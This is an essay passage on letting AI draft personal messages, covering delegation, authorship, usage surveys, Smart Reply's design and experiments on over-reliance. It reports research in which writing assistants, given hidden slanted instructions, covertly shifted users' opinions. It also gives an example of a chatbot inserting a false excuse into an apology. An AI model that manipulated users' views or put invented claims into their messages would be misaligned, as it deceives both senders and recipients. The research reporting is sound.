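# Letting AI speak for you: over-reliance, authorship and trust in personal communication

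## What it means to let an assistant speak for you

AI-mediated communication is communication between people in which an AI system modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. The term covers both a phone keyboard that corrects a typo and a chatbot that writes a whole love letter. Partners, relatives, friends and colleagues read each other's messages for more than information. A friend who receives an apology takes its wording, length and the effort behind it as evidence of how sorry the sender is. When software supplies some of the wording, it is harder to know how reliable that evidence is.

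In 2026 the artist Olivia Tai put a box on a folding table in Alamo Square, San Francisco, with a sign inviting passers-by to confess an AI secret. An Associated Press story, which ABC News carried as *Is it OK to have AI text your boyfriend?* (2026), quotes some of the replies. One person had AI write a breakup text. Another used it for a letter for a girlfriend's grandmother's 80th birthday. A third wrote: "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Tai has set up the box at over a dozen events around San Francisco and in Denver and New York, and had collected about 400 secrets by early September, according to The News International's *Americans are revealing their AI secrets* (2026).

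Replies to a box that asks for secrets can't show how common the practice is, because people who feel no guilt about it have little reason to confess. They are more useful for showing how differently people use AI. The person who sent the breakup text had presumably decided to break up and wanted help with the words, while the person who let ChatGPT answer every message from a boyfriend handed over much more.

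### From spelling to sending

The definition above follows Hancock, Naaman and Levy's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020). They require the system to work for one of the communicators, toward some communicative or interpersonal goal. They exclude conversations with Siri or Alexa because those assistants represent no other person. They also exclude the ranking of a Facebook feed, because a concept that included every algorithm between two people would be too broad to study. They classify the remaining cases along several dimensions, including magnitude (how much the AI changes the message) and autonomy (how far it can act without the sender's supervision). They compare the arrangement to the principal-agent relationship in economics, where one party delegates some authority to another.

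Delegation is handing part of the work of a message to an AI system, whether that means deciding what to say, wording it, checking it or sending it. The sender is the person in whose name the message goes out, whoever or whatever did the work. For example, someone who forgot a friend's birthday dinner and has an AI system word the apology is still the sender.

With *correction*, the sender delegates only the spelling. For example, the sender types "I'm so sorry I forgot your diner" and the phone changes "diner" to "dinner."

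A sender using word completion types "I'm so sorry I" and is about to add "forgot" when the keyboard suggests "missed". Both words fit, but "missed" admits less, and tapping it is quicker than typing six letters. The sender still decides what the message is about, but a small part of what it concedes now depends on which word the keyboard suggested.

With ready-made replies, the phone suggests answers to a message. If a friend writes "We missed you last night," it might offer "So sorry!", "Next time!" and "Hope it was fun!" Hancock and colleagues judge that the sender keeps substantial agency here, because the sender chooses whether to answer and which reply to use, and can still edit it. But the sender no longer composes the reply. A sender who forgot and wants to say so has to reject all three suggestions.

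A sender might ask a chatbot for a full draft of an apology to a friend whose birthday dinner they missed. The chatbot writes four warm sentences that mention a hard week at work and propose lunch on Saturday. The sender decided to apologise and to whom, but the chatbot supplied the tone, the length, the offer of lunch and the excuse, which is false. The sender can now only approve, edit or reject the draft, so most of their responsibility lies in reading it properly.

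*Advice on strategy.* The sender asks AI whether to text or call, whether to admit forgetting, and how soon to suggest another evening, then writes the message alone. Researchers call this AI-guided communication, and one man interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) described repeatedly asking AI what to do next with his girlfriend. On a strict reading, this is a borderline case under the definition, because the system neither modifies nor generates the message. Yet the sender may give up more by asking for advice than by asking for a draft. Someone who wants help wording an honest apology has already made the decision that matters most to the friend, while someone who asks whether to be honest is seeking advice on that decision.

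*Agents that send by themselves.* The sender has given an agent access to their messages and a standing instruction to keep up with friends. The agent detects the friend's complaint, writes an apology and sends it. The sender made a general decision weeks ago but did not decide to send this message, and may learn of the apology only when the friend replies. In 2020, Hancock and colleagues described such systems largely as a future possibility. Their examples included automated birthday wishes and online dating conversations.

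These six degrees are only roughly ordered, because magnitude and autonomy can vary independently. An agent that sends "So sorry!" unprompted writes very few words but makes nearly every decision. A chatbot that drafts a page for a careful editor writes far more but leaves most decisions to the editor.

### Who is speaking

The sociologist Erving Goffman argued in "Footing" (1979) that the ordinary word "speaker" covers several distinct roles. The animator utters the words. The author chooses the sentiments and the wording. The principal is the person whose position the words express and who is committed by them. Someone chatting over dinner usually fills all three roles. A spokesperson who reads out a minister's statement drafted by a civil servant is only the animator.

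People have long split these roles in personal and public life. A politician who delivers a ghostwritten speech is its animator and principal, and the ghostwriter is most or all of its author. Audiences broadly know this happens and still hold the politician to the promises in the speech. Greeting cards also split the roles. Someone at a card company wrote the verse, the buyer signs it, and the recipient can see from the print that the buyer didn't write it. The recipient credits the sender with choosing the card, remembering the date and adding a line by hand.

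Commentators most readily compare letting AI speak for you to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Edmond Rostand's 1897 play. The eloquent Cyrano writes love letters to Roxane for the handsome, tongue-tied Christian, and Roxane takes Christian for both author and principal. "Claude is the new Cyrano," the dating coach Carey Gaynes told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026). Gaynes complained that the dater uses "a voice that isn't yours".

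The comparison holds for concealment because the recipient of an AI-written text, like Roxane, sees no sign on the page that the words are borrowed, whereas a printed verse always shows it. It holds less well for motive. Cyrano loves Roxane, so the letters express real feelings, though not those of the man she thinks wrote them. A chatbot drafting an apology has no friendship with the recipient to mend, so if the sender doesn't mean the words, nobody does. Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) uses the same play to raise a different conflict of interest. In it, Jeff Hancock, one of the three researchers behind the definition, asks whether an assistant that belongs to Google might have interests adverse to those of the person it writes for.

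Rostand also anticipated the last degree of delegation. At the siege of Arras, Cyrano writes to Roxane far more often than Christian knows, and Christian discovers that he is the supposed author of letters he has never seen. A sender whose AI agent has already apologised on their behalf is in much the same position.

Goffman's scheme needs one adjustment to fit the apology. Goffman gave the author two tasks, choosing the sentiments and choosing the words, but AI systems let a sender delegate one and keep the other. A sender who tells a chatbot to admit the forgetting and offer to cook dinner has chosen the sentiments and delegated the words. One who takes advice on strategy may have delegated the sentiments and chosen the words. Both could truthfully say that AI helped with the message, and a recipient would probably want to know which kind of help they meant.

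The older forms also take more money or effort than a chatbot. Hiring a ghostwriter takes money and picking a card takes a trip to the shop, whereas a chatbot will produce the fortieth reply of the day as easily as the first. Scott Claessens, a researcher at the University of Bristol, told the Associated Press that people already lean on printed cards and borrowed poems, and that AI puts others off because it is so effortless.

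### Checking and trust

The assistant is still speaking for the sender, however much of the message it writes. The friend who receives the apology will hold the sender to all of it, including the hard week that never happened. Senders who delegate the wording therefore need a way to make sure they can stand behind it, and when the assistant writes the full draft, the only safeguard is to read it carefully. Research on pilots and other operators of automated equipment has terms for the ways this kind of checking fails.

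Automation complacency means checking an automated system's output less than its error rate and the stakes call for. After three good drafts, a sender may skim the fourth, which is harmless for a lunch invitation but riskier for an apology. Automation bias means following an automated suggestion over one's own judgment or contrary information, as when a sender who knows they forgot leaves the word "missed" in the draft. Over-reliance means accepting output that one would have rejected or changed after adequate checking. Sending a draft unchanged doesn't by itself show over-reliance, since the draft may have been fine.

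Trust calibration is how closely a person's trust in a system, message or sender matches what is warranted. Both senders and recipients can trust too much or too little. A recipient, for example, may take every polished apology at face value or dismiss a sincere one because of a superficial detail such as a semicolon.

### How many people do it

No large survey from 2025 or 2026 measured how many people have had AI write a message to a friend, partner or relative. The closest general figure is from YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), in which 20% of US adults said in April 2026 that they had used AI to write an email to someone. The figure was also 20% in an earlier wave, YouGov's *AI Uses*. The share who would not consider it rose from 44% in that wave to 52% in April 2026, so there is no sign here that resistance is weakening. However, "someone" could be an employer or a company, and email is used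 less than texting for personal messages. In YouGov's *Writing and AI* (2025), 74% of adults said they wrote text messages daily, and 41% said they wrote emails daily.

YouGov's questions on writing come closer to measuring degrees of delegation. In August 2025, 37% of US adults said they used AI to help them write, even if only rarely, and 41% said so in April 2026. YouGov asked those people how they used it and let them pick several answers.

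| Use of AI in writing, among people who write with it | August 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generating ideas | 50% | 51% |
| Doing research | 47% | 51% |
| Rewording specific sentences or phrases | 48% | 45% |
| Writing parts of documents or messages | 35% | 38% |
| Revising whole documents or messages | 33% | 32% |
| Writing whole documents or messages that the user edits and sends | 18% | 22% |
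| Writing whole documents or messages that the user sends without editing | 8% | 14% |

Fewer people report each use as the AI's share of the text grows. The bottom row, using AI text without editing it, matters most for over-reliance. Fourteen percent of people who write with AI report doing this, or about 6% of all US adults, up from about 3% seven months earlier. But the 2025 sample included only about 450 people who write with AI, so the six-point rise among them is barely larger than the margin of error. The question also combines work documents with personal messages, and people who didn't edit the text may still have read it.

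Asking AI for advice about other people looks at least as common as asking it for wording. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a study from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, draws on a May 2026 survey in which YouGov screened US internet users for those who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on handling difficult situations with other people. The full survey results put the group at 27% of online adults (Rainie and Husser, 2026), so the advice-seekers are roughly one online adult in seven. That is a minimum, because YouGov did not ask the other 73%. The share was lower on a differently worded question in the same survey, where 29% of the group said they ever use AI for problems in their personal relationships, including 36% of those under 45 and 14% of those older.

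British figures are consistent with this. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly did so for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems or asking for help with a decision. The respondents came from an online panel in which 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% of the British public in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC, which the paper cites. The 31% is therefore best read as applying to regular users.

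The evidence is thinner for particular kinds of message. One Briton in eight has used AI to write Christmas cards, according to TechRadar's *1 in 8 Brits have used AI to write their Christmas cards*. ABC News reports that daters most commonly use AI to draft messages to potential matches and interpret the replies, but it gives no figure. One student it interviewed could see the point of an AI-written icebreaker but would consider AI use beyond the first exchanges a small red flag. A business owner said they would rather receive an AI-written farewell than silence.

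Surveys count people, whereas chatbot companies count conversations, so a person who once had a chatbot write a breakup text is a "yes" in a survey but only one conversation among many in the companies' data. OpenAI sorted more than a million ChatGPT conversations from June 2024 to June 2025, and The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched* reports that help with writing was the second-largest category, after practical guidance. Within writing, people most often asked for edits or criticism of a text, followed by personal writing or communication. These made up 10.6% and 8% of all conversations, according to OpenAI's figures. The 8% is the best available estimate of how much chatbot use goes to composing personal messages, but it is probably too high because the category could include personal writing not addressed to anyone in particular.

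Claude usage data gives only an upper limit on the share of conversations that involve personal communication. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) shows personal use rising from 35% to 42% of conversations on Claude.ai between November 2025 and February 2026. The report counts any conversation that is neither work nor coursework as personal, and part of the rise came from students going on winter break.

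Counts based on chatbot logs and polls probably both miss the lightest forms of help, such as accepting a word suggested by a phone keyboard. Chatbot logs don't include these suggestions, and people may not think of them when a pollster asks whether they use AI to write.

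## How suggested wording changes what people say

Much of the experimental work on AI-mediated communication is about word suggestions and ready-made replies. These suit experiments well because a researcher can change the suggested words, keep everything else the same, and see what people write.

### How Smart Reply chose three answers

Google's Smart Reply showed three short answers under an incoming email, and the user could send one with a tap. Its engineers, Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), described how it worked in *Smart Reply* and reported that it accounted for 10% of all mobile replies in Inbox, a Gmail app that Google has since closed.

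The system first used a small neural network to determine whether to suggest anything. The network was meant to screen out newsletters, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. Its inputs were the words of the email and facts such as whether the sender was in the user's address book, and about 11% of messages passed.

A larger network then scored possible replies. Google had trained it on real emails and the answers people gave to them. For an incoming message *o* and a candidate reply *r* made up of the words *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, the score was

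$$P(r \mid o) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(r_i \mid o, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

A suggested reply's score is the probability of its first word given the email, times the probability of its second word given the email and the first word, and so on to the end. The score estimates how likely people in general are to answer such an email in those words. It doesn't account for what this user wants to say. Short stock phrases also tend to score higher, because every extra word multiplies the score by a number below one. If each word has a probability of 0.3, a three-word reply scores 0.027 and a twelve-word reply about 0.0000005.

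The network could only pick from a fixed list. The engineers built the list from the most frequent sentences in users' emails, used an algorithm to group them by meaning (thanks, apologies, refusals and so on), and had people check the groups. The list left out "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", along with anything unusual. In a sample of 10 million short replies, more than 40% occurred only once, so a good part of what people write to each other could never appear as a suggestion.

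The last stage chose the three replies to show. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the ten highest-scoring replies were nearly all versions of yes, such as "Yes, I'll be there" and "I will be there." The system therefore kept only the best reply from each group with similar meanings. The engineers had also noticed that refusals scored badly, perhaps because people prefer to say no less directly. If the top two replies included a yes and none of the top three was a no, the system therefore replaced the third with the highest-scoring no. The replies shown for the meeting message were "Sure, I'll be there," "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes a later version that kept a similar rule.

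Current language models also predict text piece by piece, but they have no fixed list to choose from. The app gives the model a block of text to continue, which typically contains the developer's instructions, which the user doesn't see, then the conversation so far and the user's request. Some products add a selection of the user's earlier messages. These bring the draft closer to the user's usual greetings, length and punctuation, because a continuation that matches the text before it is more probable. But they can't show what the user thinks of this invitation unless the user has written it down.

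### From "maybe" to "I'd love to!"

Suppose a woman's brother texts her, "Can you come to us for the long weekend?" On her own, she would type, "Maybe. I miss the kids but I'm worn out, and I don't want another fight with Dad. Can I tell you Thursday?"

Suppose a system built like Smart Reply has removed duplicates and ranked three replies: "I'd love to!", "Sounds great!" and "Let me check and get back to you." The third would suit the sister, who is undecided. But because the top two include a yes and none of the three is a refusal, the system replaces the third with "Sorry, I can't make it." Kannan and colleagues wanted this rule to give users "a real choice", and it does for someone who wants to refuse, but it removes the only reply that suited the sister.

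She now has three suggested replies, two that say yes and one that says no. The no is too cold, and it isn't true. "I'd love to!" comes first. In Google's data, 45% of the suggestions people used were in the first position, 35% in the second and 20% in the third. The system put the most probable reply first, so these figures can't separate the effect of position from the quality of the reply. Each suggestion has a set tone, and none is a lukewarm yes. To write her own reply, she would have to type more than a hundred characters with her thumbs.

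So she taps "I'd love to!", and her brother tells the children and makes up the spare bed. She might have used those words herself on another day. But he doesn't learn about her doubt or the reason for it, which he might have been able to do something about.

A chatbot would give her more options, but the same thing can happen. She asks it to "tell him I'll probably come, keep it friendly" and it writes, "I'd love to come! Can't wait to see the kids. I'll confirm the details soon." The only trace of her "probably" is the promise to confirm the details, which her brother will take to be about trains. She could fix this with one more instruction if she reads the draft closely enough to notice.

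### Warmer wording

In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) tested whether the tone of a keyboard's suggestions affects what people write. They had 38 people use their own phones to write four reviews each of restaurants they had visited. The keyboard offered phrases skewed toward the language of five-star reviews for two of the reviews and toward one-star language for the other two. Judges rated each sentence from 0 to 2 for positive content and, separately, for negative content.

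Reviews written with the positive keyboard averaged 1.22 for positive content, against 0.98 with the negative one. That gap is about three-quarters of the difference associated with one extra star in the writer's own rating. Negative content did not differ detectably, so people seem to have kept their complaints and added praise. However, the "negative" keyboard still leaned slightly positive, and nobody wrote without suggestions, so we can't tell how either keyboard changes reviews compared with having no suggestions.

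Arnold and colleagues also found that an ordinary predictor may favour positive phrases without anyone intending it. They trained one on equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars, then compared its phrases with what reviewers had written. At the start of a sentence, judges found the predictor's phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. Single-word suggestions showed no clear tilt towards positive wording. Participants commented more favourably on the positive keyboard, so a company that tuned its suggestions to please users could increase the tilt.

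In conversation, most of the extra warmth seems to come from the suggested replies people send. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) had 291 pairs of strangers discuss a policy issue by text. Both partners saw either Google's smart replies, a set of positive replies, a set of negative replies, or none. Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive or Google suggestions. These differences almost disappeared when the researchers removed the suggested replies people had sent from the transcripts. Conversations with Google's replies were not significantly more positive than those with no suggestions, so a commercial product's positive bias may be too small to matter in a short chat.

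An earlier laboratory study by Mieczkowski and colleagues (2021) also supports this, at least as later researchers describe it. Diamond (2024), in *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages*, reports that the suggestions were more positive than human language but that the messages users composed themselves did not become more positive. Wenker (2023), in *Who Wrote this?*, reports "marginally more positive emotion words" in the combined human and AI text. Both accounts can be true if the extra positivity was in the suggestions that people sent.

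### Actual use and suspected use

In their other experiment, Hohenstein and colleagues tested how smart replies affect the way partners see each other. They had 219 pairs converse by text and randomly decided, separately for each person, whether to offer smart replies. Nobody knew whether their partner had them. People with smart replies used them for about one message in seven, and having them available raised the number of messages sent per minute by about 10%.

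The researchers used the random availability of suggestions to estimate the effect of using them, because people who tapped suggestions often may differ in other ways from people who rarely did. Economists call this method instrumental variables. The more a person's partner used smart replies, the more cooperative the person judged the partner to be and the closer they felt to them. The method assumes that suggestions on the partner's screen affect the other person only through the suggested replies the partner sends. This looks reasonable, since having suggestions did not detectably change the tone of what people typed themselves. The estimate does not show whether people liked the warmth of the replies or their speed.

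After the conversation, participants also guessed how often their partner had used smart replies. The more use they suspected, the less cooperative and more dominant they rated the partner, and the less close they felt, even after the researchers controlled for actual use. This is a correlation, so suspicion may have worsened the ratings, or participants may have suspected more use because their partner seemed curt.

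People were also poor at guessing who had used AI, with a correlation of 0.22 between suspected and actual use. A sender who taps "Sounds great!" may therefore seem warm, while someone who types every word in a flat style may be blamed for using AI.

In the same experiment, people whose partners used more smart replies wrote more positively themselves, even in the messages they typed, which hints that warmth may spread from one person to the other. But the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.031), and the experiment with four kinds of suggestions showed little sign of it.

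### Opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, studied whether suggestions can change what people argue as well as how warmly they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to answer a Reddit-style post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. The researchers added an instruction, hidden from the writer, to each request to the language model, GPT-3, telling it to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. They had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model would continue a writer's strong argument for the other side.

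Participants whose AI assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and those whose assistant was critical of it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Convenience explains some of this, since people who finished quickly shifted most toward the assistant's view. But people who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also shifted, and on average participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text.

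Their views also shifted. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few noticed the slant. Only 30% of people whose view the assistant contradicted said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those it agreed with.

A larger study by some of the same researchers later repeated the finding on other issues. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on issues such as the death penalty while an assistant argued one side. According to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*, their attitudes ended up almost half a point closer to the assistant's position, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone.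 Three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning participants before or after writing did not help. "Their attitudes about the issues still shifted," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that the shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of people shown suggestions who accepted none. In the findings on tone, by contrast, the effect nearly disappeared when researchers excluded the tapped messages. A plausible reason is that a suggested argument gives writers something to think about even if they reject it, while a suggested "Sounds great!" has an effect only if they send it. But reading can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant shifted people's views more than similar material presented as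 static text.

Jakesch and colleagues offer another possible explanation, from self-perception theory. People without a settled attitude may work out what they think from what they have just done, including what they have just written.

### Sounding like everyone else

Suggestions come from what is common in the training data, so heavy use should make people's writing more alike. In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (2020), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos found that people wrote shorter image captions with fewer unexpected words when they had suggestions. Harvard SEAS's *Predictive text systems change what we write* also describes the captions as "less colorful (literally)".

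Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked whose style people converge on. They had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and draft an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. About half wrote alone, and the rest had inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Although the researchers didn't instruct the model to favour any culture, the first festival it suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi.

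The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 for a perfect match. The average similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Most of this increase came from changes in the Indian texts. Suggestions moved Indians' writing toward unassisted American writing more than they moved Americans' writing toward unassisted Indian writing, though both effects were small.

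One Indian participant who wrote alone described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi with the family and light earthen lamps. Another, who wrote with AI suggestions, called it "a time for family gatherings and joyous celebrations". Because these are different people, the contrast illustrates the finding but can't prove it on its own.

The change was largest in the emails, the task closest to the messages people send each other. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell Indian from American writers. It was right on 82.9% of emails written without suggestions but only 60% of those written with them, little better than the roughly 55% it would have scored by always guessing "Indian". The 60% figure is imprecise because there were only 65 assisted emails. Still, the drop is hard to explain by people switching from Diwali to Christmas, because a request for leave need not mention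 either. Better grammar did not explain the convergence across the four tasks either, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors.

### Rejecting and retyping suggestions

People do turn suggestions down, and some are plainly unsuitable. In early versions of Smart Reply, the most common suggestion was "I love you", according to a *New Yorker* article that Wenker quotes. The model had no information about whether the user was writing to a sibling or a boss, so Google filtered out emotional statements. Wenker also describes how Google's Smart Compose, which finishes sentences in Gmail, would suggest "him" after a mention of an investor and "her" after a mention of a nurse. Its developers removed all gendered pronouns from the suggestions. Fixes like these prevent embarrassment by reducing the range of words on offer, so they also remove suggestions that would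 suit some messages, such as "I love you" to a sibling.

Robertson and colleagues (2021) studied problematic email suggestions in *"I Can't Reply with That"*. According to Wenker, they found that writers often compensate for overly positive suggestions by toning them down. This suggests that users are not always passive, and it may help explain why their own messages in some experiments stayed less positive than the suggestions.

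In Wenker's own workplace study, conducted in July 2022, 346 employees of two large German companies answered twelve emails adapted from the inbox of a head of sales. They could choose one of three suggested replies or write their own. One group saw suggestions that employees had written, another saw AI suggestions, and a third saw the same AI suggestions but had only a few seconds per email. Wenker scored the tone of the replies from −1 (most negative) to +1 (most positive).

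| Suggestions shown | Average tone of suggestions | Average tone of replies | Replies that used a suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by employees | 0.36 | 0.47 | 92.1% |
| Written by AI | 0.55 | 0.58 | 87.4% |
| Written by AI, with a few seconds to answer | 0.55 | 0.64 | 83.0% |

Wenker argues that the suggestions primed people to be more positive and that this amounts to a loss of agency. The figures could also have a simpler explanation. About nine in ten replies were suggestions, so more positive suggestions would have made the replies more positive even without priming. The instructions also told participants to answer neutrally or with moderate agreement when in doubt.

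Surprisingly, people in a hurry used fewer suggestions, and the drop was steepest where the suggestions fitted badly. For an email that asked two questions, people used an AI suggestion 69.6% of the time without a time limit, but only 54.0% with one. They typed a reply instead of looking for the least bad suggestion. But it is easier to notice that a reply answers only one of two questions than that it is a little too warm, and the replies people gave in a hurry were the most positive of all.

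Some participants typed a suggestion word for word into the box for their own replies, or combined two suggestions into one. Wenker interprets this as a deliberate attempt to regain control, and notes that Robertson and colleagues described similar behaviour in one participant as a "desire for greater control". Retyping a suggestion gives the recipient the same words as selecting it, but the sender has to go through them one at a time and can reconsider a word such as "love".

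### From strangers to friends

No one in these experiments was writing to a person they cared about. The restaurant reviews and essays had no particular reader, the policy chats ended after about seven minutes, and the request for leave went to an imaginary boss. Some of the results carry over to close relationships better than others.

The opinion findings probably apply least directly to personal messages. Most people have firmer views about their own brother than about whether social media is good for society, and participants in the 2023 study accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant disagreed with them. Paid participants also have a reason to finish quickly, which someone texting a partner may not. The exception is a sender who hasn't made up their mind. If self-perception theory is right, the sister who sent "I'd love to!" might become keener on the weekend. She might equally resent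 having agreed to it. Nobody has tested this. Both co-writing studies measured attitudes soon after the writing, so they can't show how long such a change would last.

The effect on tone is small, but it matters more between people who are close. A restaurant review that is slightly too kind does readers little harm. In a reply to an invitation or an apology, the recipient largely wants to know how warm the sender is, and may make plans based on that. People can also get suggestions with every message they write, whereas the experiments lasted minutes.

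Convergence in style seems likely to carry over to personal messages, since it showed up in an ordinary email and doesn't depend on the writer being undecided. A friend couldn't tell from one "Sounds great!" that Smart Reply had suggested it, because its suggestions were phrases that large numbers of people already used. A friend is more likely to notice in a long message. Wenker cites a rule of thumb from the *New Yorker* article that generic wording is acceptable at six words and awkward by ten.

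The improvement in how partners saw each other is the result to be most careful with. Strangers in a seven-minute chat have only the messages to judge each other by, so a few warm phrases can strongly affect their impressions. But the brother has known his sister all his life. He may know that she never uses exclamation marks, and he'll see on Saturday whether she is glad to be there.

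## Why people send drafts they have not properly checked

The sister who asked a chatbot to say she would "probably" come for the weekend could easily have missed that the draft left out "probably". Psychologists were studying similar lapses in pilots and other people who monitor machines that are nearly always right long before chatbots existed.

### Attention goes where it seems to be needed

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias, which researchers had usually treated separately, and explained both by how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once. They attend to the tasks they must do by hand and neglect the automated one, because it seems to need no supervision. Automation bias arises in a similar way, because the suggestion is already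 on the screen and weighing it against other evidence takes attention that the person is using elsewhere. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate complacency.

On this account, even a sender who is neither lazy nor gullible may skim a draft. Someone who answers her brother while cooking dinner watches the stove, because the food will burn if she doesn't. The chatbot's drafts have been fine so far, and each good one makes it seem safer to check the next less closely.

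The resulting mistakes come in two forms. People overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag (errors of omission), and they act on its incorrect advice (errors of commission). Studies of aviation and monitoring tasks have found both, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks.

Errors of omission and errors of commission can both occur in a single text message. Suppose a friend writes that her mother is back in hospital, that her party has moved to the 14th, and that she hopes you can still make it. The assistant drafts: "The 14th works! I've been looking forward to this for weeks. I'll come early and help you set up." A sender who taps "send" makes an error of omission, because the reply leaves out her mother. The sender also makes two errors of commission if they haven't been looking forward to the party for weeks and never meant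 to offer to come early.

The missing line about the mother is probably the hardest of the three to catch. Unlike a false sentence, an omission isn't visible in the draft, so the sender has to go back to the friend's message and compare. Phone apps can make this awkward. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, found that the AI reply features in Gmail, Outlook and other mobile email apps typically opened the draft in a pop-up that hid the incoming email, so the user had to judge the reply from memory.

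### Only the sender can mark the draft

Some parts of a personal message, such as the date of a party, can be checked against outside facts. But only the sender can say how sorry they are or how much they want to promise. A proofreader or a second chatbot could correct the grammar of "I've been looking forward to this for weeks", but neither could tell whether it is true.

The sender therefore has to compare the draft with their own view, but reading the draft may change that view. In the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues, people who wrote with an opinionated assistant moved towards its opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this finding among its examples of automation bias. In the aviation cases, however, the pilot can check the autopilot against an altimeter, whose reading the autopilot does not bias. A person who was vaguely put out by a friend's silence, and who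 reads "I was really hurt that you didn't call" in a fluent draft, may conclude that they felt hurt. They can then check the sentence conscientiously and still approve it.

When a draft changes what senders think they feel, the change isn't always a mistake. People often work out what they feel by trying to put it into words, and a draft may express it better than they could. To tell whether the draft clarified or distorted their feelings, a researcher would need to ask them what they felt before they saw it and again some weeks later, when the wording was no longer fresh. Senders who decide what they want to say before asking for a draft at least have something to check it against.

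### When checking is worth the effort

Reading every draft with full care would use up much of the time the assistant saves. A simple rule gives the point at which a check is worth making:

$$p \times c \times H > E$$

Here *p* is the chance that the draft is wrong, *c* is the chance that checking catches the error, *H* is the harm if the error goes out, and *E* is the effort of checking. Harm and effort need the same unit, so we can measure both in minutes, counting harm as the time it would take to put things right.

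In an invented example, Ana's assistant gets 20% of drafts wrong and she misses 20% of the errors, so 4% of her messages go out wrong. Ben has a much better assistant, which gets only 5% of drafts wrong. But he has learned to trust it and misses 80% of its errors, so 4% of his messages go out wrong too.

Ben's carelessness is partly reasonable. Ana catches an error in 16% of her messages, so a minute of checking is worthwhile whenever an error would take more than about six minutes to repair. Ben catches an error in only 1% of his, so his threshold is 100 minutes. But he catches so few partly because he checks badly. If he read as closely as Ana does, he would catch an error in 4% of his messages, his threshold would fall to 25 minutes, and only 1% of his messages would go out with an error.

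Ben can reasonably skip the check on a lunch invitation, since he can correct a wrong time with one more text. He should read an apology to an old friend slowly, even though his assistant is usually right, because a mistake could do far more harm than the loss of 25 minutes.

Senders also have trouble estimating *p*. The friend whose mother is in hospital may feel hurt but say nothing, and the sender then counts the reply as another good draft. A sender who thinks only of their own inconvenience will set *H* too low, because the friend bears much of the harm.

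Effort matters in experiments too. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, describe earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who treated relying on AI as a choice people make by weighing its benefits and drawbacks. They found that people rely on AI less when checking its answer is easier than doing the task themselves.

### Replies that missed the point

The most direct evidence on unchecked messages comes from two studies by Zindulka and colleagues, who were testing a new way to answer email on a phone. In their design, the user taps a sentence in the incoming email and gets two positive, two negative and two neutral suggestions for responding to it. Users can type a few words to steer the suggestions or write a response themselves.

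In the first study, 17 people used the app on their own phones for five days, answering two simulated emails a day. The emails were long, with a median of 227 words. People accepted about nine suggestions per email, nearly 80% of them without typing anything to refine them. For 30% of the emails, the whole reply consisted of unedited suggestions.

These figures are consistent with over-reliance but don't establish it. The emails were fictional and participants had no real answer to give, so any plausible reply was as good as another. The researchers suspected that some participants were satisficing (settling for the first acceptable option to save effort), but they couldn't distinguish this from participants liking the suggestions.

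They therefore designed the main study so that replies could be wrong. Each of nine emails came with a briefing that set out what the reply had to convey. For an invitation to a high school reunion, for example, the briefing said the participant was unavailable on a certain date. The language model had no access to the briefings, just as a real assistant has no access to what its user hasn't told it. Each of the 126 participants answered three emails by typing, three with full generation, where the AI wrote a whole reply with or without a prompt, and three with a mixed design. The mixed design combined the sentence-by-sentence suggestions with a button that had the AI polish or write the entire email. Two researchers then read every reply to check whether it covered the key information.

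| How people wrote the reply | Replies that missed a key point of the briefing |
|---|---|
| Typing by hand | 13% |
| Full generation | 18% |
| Mixed design | 23% |
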